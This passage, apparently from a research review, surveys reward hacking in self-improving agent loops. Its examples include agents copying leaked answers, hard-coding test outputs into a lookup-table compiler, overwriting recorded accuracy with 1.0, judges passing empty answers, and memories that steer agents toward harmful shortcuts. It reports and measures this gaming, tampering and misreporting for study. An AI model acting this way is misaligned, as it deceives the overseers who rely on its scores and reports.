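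Rating every codebase 3 can give a lower average error than using a judge that is consistently too generous. Suppose the reference ratings for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33, while that of a constant 3 is 0.67, even though the constant provides no information about any codebase. The error measured the judge's skill only while its ratings came from reading code. The edit broke the link between the error and that skill, as in the DGM case.

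Other faults in the scoring programs penalised good work. One script crashed when an agent returned correct findings as a list instead of the expected structure. Another required an extracted passage and the reference passage to share at least half of their combined words, so it failed agents that sensibly quoted only the operative sentence.

A wrong reference answer did more lasting harm. Because of a bug, the program that imported human reviews recorded some contracts as compliant even though the reviewer had described a violation. One of these contracts lacked compulsory tax clauses, and the agent lost marks for correctly pointing this out. The optimiser, the model that rewrites prompts, then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

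The largest false scores came from leaked answers. Agents with file access found saved results from earlier runs, which contained the expected answers, and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis set, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Some of that gap could come from losing the tools as well as the leaked answers. On six sets of cases, the runs with leaked answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

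A mistake in the test set exposed the copying. One reference answer treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. The agents gave the same answer, which they could not have reached by honestly reading the contract.

In another loop, the judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The keywords had been a by-product of understanding the defect, so this is causal Goodhart too. It also comes close to adversarial Goodhart, because a model was searching for ways to raise the judge's scores.

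The judges' errors often favoured polish over substance. One judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it would run out of memory under sustained load and a human expert gave it 1. The same judge praised code that silently discarded every error as "defensive". Another judge failed an agent that had found a forbidden 36-month contract term, for not mentioning a stray semicolon. A third rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a stock phrase. Random errors partly cancel out over many cases, but a consistent bias pushes the loop towards whatever the judge overrates.

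Wahi then tried to correct the code-quality judge over six rounds, mainly by rewriting its scoring guide:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original guide | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each rating | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caps on ratings for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps for verification | 24 | 0.65 |
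| 5 | Caps on ratings for leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Same guide, but reasons before the rating | 28 | 0.57 |

None of the four rewrites produced more exact matches than the original guide. Round 6 changed only the order of the output. Models tend to justify a rating they have already given, but they can use their reasons to choose the rating if they write the reasons first. Wahi concludes that structural constraints work better than instructions, which a judge can ignore.

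The evidence for this is thin. The judge matched the reference ratings on only three more codebases in round 6 than in round 1, and a calibrated model, not human engineers, supplied 39 of the 54 ratings. The tuning also overfitted, an example of regressional Goodhart. One judge prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 codebases used for tuning but 51.9% on the full set. Wahi's broader response was to add fixed acceptance rules that a judge's approval cannot override.

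Judges of whole agent runs can make a similar mistake by crediting a confident account of an action that failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model as a judge of simulated customer-service runs. The simulator's database showed whether each run had succeeded. The judge's false-pass rate was 17.3% with general criteria and 11.5% with criteria that an automatic search had fitted to other runs with known outcomes. The difference came from only three runs, too few to rule out chance.

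Some judges accept outputs with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges approved a single colon as an answer. In the same study, meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases produced average false-pass rates of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

When researchers used a judge with this weakness as the reward in training, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, on mathematics problems, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly to empty answers. These are examples of extremal Goodhart, since training pushed the model toward outputs unlike the ordinary answers on which people usually compare judges with human graders. Those comparisons are weak evidence of how a judge will score an empty answer.

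### Self-reported scores

EvoMap is an online network where AI agents publish instructions for solving tasks and can reuse those of other agents. It works like a shared store of harness parts. For *Behind EvoMap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.5 million published items from 128,000 agents over 47 days.

EvoMap gives each item a score, and an item needs at least 25 points before other agents can find it. Publishers earn credits for items that pass. The official formula is

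score = 0.35I + 0.30U + 0.20V + 0.15F,

where U measures reuse by other agents, V their votes and F how recently agents have used the item. I is an "intrinsic" score fixed at publication. Because 98% of items were never reused and 99% had no votes, I accounts for most of the differences between items.

The intrinsic score averages six quantities, and the publishing agent supplies five of them:

- its confidence that the solution works
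- the number of successful validations in a row
- the size of the code change, with smaller changes scoring higher
- how precisely the item states when to use it
- the length of its summary

The sixth is the publisher's record with earlier items.

Honest values would be informative, since small, well-documented changes are less likely to break things. Submissions that won EvoMap's task competitions had a slightly higher median score than the others, 38.7 against 35.5. But the score helps decide the winner, which accounts for some of this difference.

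Ye and colleagues tested how easily an agent could fake the self-reported values. They published items whose text was a paraphrased research abstract, labelled them as tests, and varied only those values, with 30 items for each setting. The items solved no task, but they averaged 38.6 points with typical values, 40.2 with ideal values and 23.9 with the worst values. Changing from typical to ideal values raised them from the 65th to the 75th percentile of accepted solutions.

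The claimed size of the code change had the largest effect. Starting from the ideal values, raising the claim from five changed lines in one file to 300 in eight files lowered the score to 36.0. Reducing the stated confidence from 0.99 to 0.10 lowered it only to 37.8.

Inflated claims gain little over typical ones because typical claims are already favorable. The median item reports a confidence of 0.93 and 323 successful validations in a row, but such a streak is weak evidence if the validation cannot fail. Among sets of instructions that should contain validation commands, 66.0% had none, 18.2% had only trivial ones, such as printing a message, and at most 15.8% had a meaningful check.

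Ye and colleagues say that agents learned to bypass validation. The data are consistent with this, but also with agents never writing proper tests because nothing required them. Few publishers seem to have tuned their numbers, since only 1.4% of accepted solutions claimed the ideal size of change. The network clearly has the conditions for adversarial Goodhart, because agents earn credits for high scores and supply most of the numbers used to calculate them, but it is less clear how many agents have exploited this.

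### Confidence and majority vote as rewards

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. They can use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens it writes, or how often its repeated answers to a question agree. Researchers have used both measures as rewards in reinforcement learning when they had no answer key. These experiments change the model's weights, unlike the loops that edit prompts and code, but they show in detail what happens when confidence becomes the target.

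With a majority-vote reward, the model answers each question many times. Answers that match the most common one earn 1 and all others earn 0. This works at first because correct answers match each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. It can help even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers to a hard question, and the most common one appears three times. The vote wrongly rewards those three but correctly gives 0 to the other 17, so 85% of the rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, at the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were.

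This advantage disappears as the answers converge. If training leads the model to give the same wrong answer 18 times out of 20, then 90% of the rewards are wrong, even though the majority answer has not changed.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive why agreement keeps growing. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training penalises departures from the current model. The best possible update under this reward changes p to

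p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β is 1, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual training steps move the probability in the same direction, but by less. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a proposition on majority-vote rewards, and identifies the result as reward hacking when the most likely answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong more often on harder questions, so the reward is least reliable on the questions where the model has the most to learn.

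He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on three separate benchmarks fell. Changing the training settings mainly altered when this happened. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

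Other runs failed sooner. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which agreement quickly reached its maximum and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a Qwen model gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then answered 0. Because the model gave the same answer on every attempt, it earned the full reward.

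Rewards based on token probabilities fail in their own ways. He and colleagues compared four of them with majority voting:

- **Probability of the whole answer.** This reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have about 0.00003. The model learned to give answers that were too brief.
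- **Low entropy, averaged over the answer.** Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Two versions of this reward led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.
- **Self-certainty.** This reward measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. Like majority voting, it declined more slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

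These are cases of extremal Goodhart. Moderate differences in confidence help predict accuracy, but training raises confidence until it is as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Confidence rewards can still be useful in short training runs on small sets of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2% with majority voting. They warn that the model had probably seen problems from that competition in its original training, so the gain may overstate what the method can do.

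Most of the effect seems to come from strengthening what the model already prefers. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward, its most likely answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. They also trained on six problems where the highest-reward attempt was usually wrong, and the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

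*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority voting can replace verification, and whether the errors in a batch of questions share a component. Unrelated errors would partly cancel when training averages over the batch. If the vote rewards the answer 0 on every question, the errors all push the model the same way and do not cancel.

Average accuracy can also stay flat or rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Gupta and Joshi cite results from three models in which training without an answer key made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy on a single attempt didn't fall. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve and had lost others that they used to solve occasionally.

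A harness loop could reach the same state much faster. If it scored each candidate by how often repeated attempts agree, adding "always answer 0" to the agent's prompt would get a perfect score in one edit.

### Evaluator stress tests

An evaluator stress test changes the form and the content of an agent's work separately and measures how much the score changes. A sound score should barely move when the test changes only the form, and should fall when it removes the content.

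To estimate how much of a gain comes from form, one can have a separate model rewrite the old and new versions' outputs in the same plain style, then score them again. Suppose a judge's average score rises from 50 to 70 between versions, but the rewritten outputs score 52 and 57. The gain shrinks from 20 points to 5, which suggests that about three quarters of it came from form. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of this kind on a model trained with a scorer of individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the model's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

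The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning. A copied answer is still correct after rephrasing, so this test would not have caught the agents that read the saved results. The rewriting can also lose information or correct mistakes, so someone has to check that the content stayed the same.

Tests that remove the content are simpler. Ye and colleagues ran EvoMap's validation commands in an environment without the solution they were meant to validate. Any command that still passed was meaningless. A failure proved less, since it showed only that the command needed the solution.

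The same approach would have exposed the emptied judge prompt. Any real judge should score better than one that always answers 3, and the original judge did not. In the DGM experiment, a tester could have added an invented tool call, in the new log format, to agent 114's output, and the check would not have detected it.

Passing a stress test rules out only the weaknesses it covers. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers retrained to reject the tricks already found. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that false passes had caused in earlier training runs, but a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

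A stress test on an early version's outputs may also be a poor guide to how well the same evaluator will judge later, improved versions of the agent. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

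## Passing the visible tests without solving the task

A test that runs the code is harder to game than a format check or a judge, because the code has to produce the right output. But a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program will receive. An agent that sees the tests, or its score on them, can raise that score by handling only the inputs the tests cover.

Suppose a shop needs a function that calculates the price at checkout. Members get 10% off, and a coupon then takes off another $5. The agent sees three tests, all for a $100 item: a customer with no discount pays $100, a member pays $90, and a non-member with a coupon pays $95. It writes:

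```python
def checkout(price, member, coupon):
    if member:
        return price * 0.9
    if coupon:
        return price - 5
    return price
```

The function passes all three tests and applies each discount correctly on its own. A hidden test then checks the price for a member with a coupon, who should pay $85. The function returns $90 because it stops before it reaches the coupon.

The agent could also have stored the three expected prices in a table and looked them up. That version would pass the same tests but fail on a $200 item. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists such hard-coding among the ways modern agents often cheat. Code can also be tailored to the input sizes in the tests. If every test of a sorting routine uses 1,024 numbers, a routine that works only for that length will pass, and may run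 faster than a general one.

The lookup table is plainly a cheat, while the missing combination could be an honest oversight, but both get a perfect visible score.

### Faster code that did not speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often gains on a visible score carry over to a more realistic one. Despite the title, the agents improved other programs rather than their own code, though in the same kind of loop. The full study, which the same team reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in five agent configurations. Each combination of model, configuration and task had three runs of 100 steps.

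Most of the tasks came from KernelBench, where agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's operations on a graphics processor. On these 43 tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast the model trained, a result the agent never saw. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training, or if the training test failed.

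Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. For these tasks, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and its hidden score came from all of them.

By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. In the basic configuration, the rate on KernelBench was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate but the largest average gap between visible and real gains.

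Some edits that produce such results are clear exploits. For example, a kernel can run faster if it skips computing gradients, but it is then useless for training because a network needs gradients to learn. Other edits fit the code to a narrow range of input sizes or change the numerical precision of the whole program.

The percentages show how often the visible score was misleading, however, and not how often an agent cheated by exploiting a weakness. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs twice as fast shortens training by only 1%. Measurement noise or a small slowdown elsewhere can hide that gain, even though the agent did what the task asked. On ALE-Bench, "hacking" means overfitting to the visible cases.

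On KernelBench, the visible score became more misleading as the search went on. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps and that later steps increasingly favour exploits. The definition of hacking probably accounts for some of the growth, because a task can count as hacked only once its visible score has improved, and longer runs give more tasks time to improve.

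### Asking the agent to check itself

Four of the five configurations added a self-critique step called retrospection, in which the agent reviewed the history of its search, including the code changes and their scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, later prompts included a warning about this. Retrospection added no tests and did not change how the system scored or selected versions.

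| When the agent reviewed its search | Hacking rate on KernelBench | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two settings reduced the KernelBench rate by 17 and 19 points. One was to review with 15% probability, and that result may not recur, because probabilities of 10% and 20% did not help. The other was to review every new best score, which looks more sensible but also raised the ALE-Bench rate by about 21 points.

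The difference may arise because a reviewer can see in the code that a kernel skips its gradients, whereas a contest program that overfits may look reasonable. The agent could not see hidden scores, so its review could catch only problems that showed in the code or the visible results.

### Whole systems instead of single functions

*SpecBench* extends the comparison to 30 larger projects. They range in size from a JSON parser, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and between 15 and 159 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features, like the hidden test of the checkout function. They require nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets, so an agent could in principle do the same.

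The benchmark's measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. On one task, agents built a SQL database. The visible tests checked separately whether it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and agents often wrote separate code for each. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points, because the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

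Across about 2,000 runs, most scores on the visible tests were close to the maximum, while scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, tended to have larger gaps between the two, but even the strongest models had a gap. Longer tasks also had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on projects whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with over 25,000.

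The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The trend is loose (R² = 0.21), so code size alone predicts the gap in any one run poorly. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. No search method kept the gap small for every agent. With Claude Code, it was between 43 and 48 points under all three methods tested.

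*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that honestly tries and fails will also show a gap. This would help explain why weaker models have larger gaps. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found few deliberate exploits and many features that worked only in isolation. A small gap doesn't always mean that a program works, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

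To check whether agents neglected combinations of features only because no visible test covered them, researchers added such tests to the visible suite and left the hidden tests unchanged. If that were the only reason, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests seem to help when the agent can already do the work but has had no reason to.

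The clearest exploit also came from the C compiler task, in which the agent has to write a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

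Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search ranked programs by visible score, so it chose the table. Ranking them by hidden score would have kept the real compiler.

People who build software with an AI agent can miss the same kind of gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed all of the standard suite of more than 900 test programs that the project used to check it, but on *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

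Claude's compiler failed almost exclusively on invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. A C compiler should reject these, but Claude's accepted them, and the standard suite had never tested for this. About half of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite the compiler had already passed, so the 83.3% pass rate probably overstates its performance.

### A lineage that hacked less

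Srikanth and colleagues found that agents hacked less over successive generations of AIDE², the system that improves an agent for machine-learning research, although a loop that rewards high scores might be expected to have the opposite effect. They took the starting agent and the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, and had each optimise KernelBench kernels for speed in isolation. They then put the kernels into training runs for a language model and two kinds of image model, which gave 38 pairs of kernel and training run.

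The starting agent hacked on 21 pairs (55%), the version from step 47 on 15 (39%), and the final version on 12 (32%). The company's own human-designed agent, the product of two years' work, hacked on 15 (39%). The final version hacked on only three fewer pairs than the human-designed agent, a difference too small to rule out chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single lineage, and pairs that share a kernel are not independent.

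The system never measured hacking when it selected versions, and none of its selection tasks involved kernels. Its grading may still have discouraged hacking, because the grade came from private data, and an agent that overfitted to the public score visible on each task would tend to earn a lower grade. In the *SpecBench* runs, by contrast, the search selected on the same visible score that the agent was trying to raise.

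Srikanth and colleagues say that the rates do not identify which rewrites caused the fall. To find out, they would have to remove the changes one at a time and measure hacking again. The final version differs from the starting agent in several ways that could matter:

- Every prompt for writing code includes a reminder that private data will determine the score, and a request for solutions that generalise.
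- The agent asks the model to try again if the code it returns is nearly empty.
- The search keeps several strategies going at once and no longer always builds on the top scorer.
- Prompts contain a short summary of earlier attempts, not the full history.

The final version also has a rule that could guard against hacking by marking down solutions whose scores are far from those of the other leading candidates. The rule cannot explain the fall, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs. Another rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script, but for only one task.

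### How often current models cheat on single tasks

The added reminder is a plausible cause, because warnings reduce cheating in most models. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this on 89 command-line tasks. For each task, they placed a folder with the solution and tests where the agent could find it, along with a note explaining the files' purpose. Software recorded every time the agent opened a planted file, so the count did not depend on a judge's opinion.

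The researchers ran five models without a warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be an information leak" | "Do not open solution or test files" | "Do not read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
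| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The vaguest warning cut the rate by roughly half for four of the models but did not help with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Roth and colleagues consider this warning the most realistic condition, because designers rarely know in advance which weakness an agent will find. With it, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks.

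The rates are a lower bound on hacking, since the software could not detect any other exploit. But opening the files isn't always deceptive, especially without a warning. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

The figures also depend heavily on the kind of cheating a benchmark measures. Roth and colleagues ran every model except Gemini on two other benchmarks. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by special-casing them. The four models special-cased the tests on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark for reward hacking, they cheated on at most 2% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench, so no single number describes how prone a model is to cheat.

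Newer models cheat less often on some tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

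The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may cheat no more often than GPT-6.2 Sol. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than passing tests without solving the task. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

### Why these rates do not carry over to a loop

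Cheating that is rare on single tasks can still be common among the versions a loop selects, as with the rare scorer bug described earlier. If each of 80 candidates had an independent 0.8% chance of containing a cheat, and a cheat always beat honest work, the winner would be a cheat about 47% of the time. A real loop will not match these assumptions exactly, and Gray Swan did not measure how often agents write cheats into their own harnesses. But the lookup-table compiler shows that one cheat can be enough to displace an honest program.

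The rate also depends on how many tasks have a weakness to exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which researchers told three models to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work. Without access to the checking code, the models succeeded on 22% of the tasks. This does not show how often agents would cheat unprompted, but a loop that returns to the same tasks for many rounds has many chances to find a weakness.

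Agents in a loop can often also see earlier work, which single-task tests leave out. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. The agents were built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before there was any earlier work to see, and 94% cheated after seeing an accepted submission that had cheated.

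Fewer agents cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, but 34% still did. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected how agents handled a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid studied teams, not self-improving agents, but a loop that shows each new version its highest-scoring predecessors creates similar conditions.

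The rate of cheating could also be lower inside a loop than on single tasks if the loop selects on results that cheating does not improve. AIDE² may be an example. Measuring this rate directly would require planting detectable shortcuts, like those of Roth and colleagues, in a loop's selection tasks and counting how many accepted versions use them.

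## How a corrupted score is passed on to later versions

An agent that cheats on one task gets one false result. In a self-improvement loop, the system may keep the edit that produced it, copy that edit into new versions and build further edits on it. The false result then affects which versions the system selects later.

The DGM's rule for choosing parents shows how quickly a false score could spread. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.05. If an edit makes its recorded score 100%, its weight rises to 0.99, about 21 times as high. The agent's first working child halves that weight, but the child inherits the edit and also gets a false score of 100%, so the two have a combined weight of 1.49. After some rounds, much of the archive could descend from this agent. All its descendants would have the same perfect score, so their scores could not be used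 to identify the better ones.

The DGM's agents could not simply rewrite their SWE-bench scores, because those came from the benchmark's own tests. Other self-improvement loops give the agent access to more of the scoring and bookkeeping.

### Where tampering can occur

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term harness tampering, classify each case by the part of the loop it affects and the obligation it breaks. They divide the loop into five parts. Execution loads and runs a version, evaluation turns its output into a score, and selection decides which versions to keep. Recording stores versions and results, and propagation supplies stored code, notes or results to later rounds.

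The table gives the seven obligations, with a hypothetical breach of each.

| Obligation | What must be true | Hypothetical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Scoring answers by their length |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saving a timeout as a pass |
| Procedural integrity | Each step follows its set procedure | Rerunning only the failed tasks before scoring |
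| Access boundaries | The agent uses only what it is allowed to use | Reading the hidden tests |
| Protected state | Protected files keep their contents | Changing a reference answer |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Giving a candidate its parent's results |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving crashed tasks out of the average |

The two lines that replace an agent's real accuracy with 1.0 before saving it are a failure of representational fidelity in recording.

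Later versions can build on tampering that breaches completeness by leaving tasks out of the score. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks, solves 20 and crashes on 15. Its true score is 40%, but if an edit leaves out the crashed tasks, the score becomes 20 out of 35, or 57%. From then on, a version can raise its score by crashing on tasks it would otherwise fail, which gave no advantage before the edit.

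Both labels depend only on how a change alters the code and its records. A case can count as tampering even if the model meant no harm and the score did not rise.

### An audit of published runs

To test how well language models detect tampering, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in recorded harness changes from three self-improving systems. Each pair had one tampering edit and one harmless edit, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, at about 30 times the cost.

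Wang and colleagues then had Luna audit the published runs of several systems, including the DGM, its successor HyperAgents, ADAS (which writes new agent programs), and AFlow (which searches for better workflows).

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
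| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over runs. To calculate them, the researchers traced each final agent back through its parents and counted the findings that were still active. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some of these dated from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds. Several of AFlow's final agents had no active findings, but its runs lasted 20 rounds at most.

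The auditor's false alarms could account for a large part of these rates. A harness change often contains many edits, and each could trigger a false alarm. If Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, a clean change with ten edits would produce at least one finding 48% of the time, and one with twenty edits 73%. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than this, because the planted ones were designed to resemble tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the published rates too low. When systems are compared, one that makes smaller changes would have fewer findings even if it tampered just as often.

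Luna was worse at naming the type of tampering. It gave the right role for 40.2% of the planted tampering edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong. The breakdown by type is therefore uncertain. For example, 59% of the findings in HyperAgents concern evaluation, although its agents could not edit the official evaluator. Many of these findings may be about checks inside the agent's own code, which might not have changed its official score.

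A flagged edit made early may survive for a long time without having raised the score. Selection tends to remove edits that lower the score, but an edit that doesn't affect it lasts as long as its lineage. Early edits also have more descendants than late ones, whatever they do. To find out whether a flagged edit raised the score, researchers would have to remove it and run the agent again.

The audit is consistent with the report by the DGM's creators that they found no hard-coded answers, because it also counts faults such as incomplete records. It is good evidence that loops can keep questionable edits for many rounds, but weaker evidence of how many such edits there are. It does not measure how much they inflated the scores.

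### Stored experience that favours a proxy

Memory is also part of the harness, so an agent can inherit a bad habit without any change to its code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions with the feedback they received and consulted these records in later conversations. The simulation lasted 100 rounds, with ten test queries after every ten rounds.

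The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers suddenly rose. In the ten rounds before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Every entry in its memory was accurate, but the rating was a poor measure of the company's interests.

One run with ten test queries is too little evidence to tell how common this is. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history in which a harmful shortcut had scored well, followed by a new request. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply.

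None of the models gave an unsafe answer without the memories, so the memories caused the failures. But the researchers had written the memories to mislead, so 60% is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use. Telling the models to treat memories as "for reference only" lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Memory can weaken an agent's safeguards even when the stored tasks are harmless. Another agent in the study saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

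*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-improvement makes models more likely to follow misleading memories. The test used 41 similar cases and two systems, AZR and R-Zero, which retrain a model on problems it sets itself. After this training, five of the six models resisted the memories less often. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted them in 61.0% of cases before training with R-Zero and 34.1% after. Most of this drop was in medicine and finance, because the original model had already failed most of the service and sales cases.

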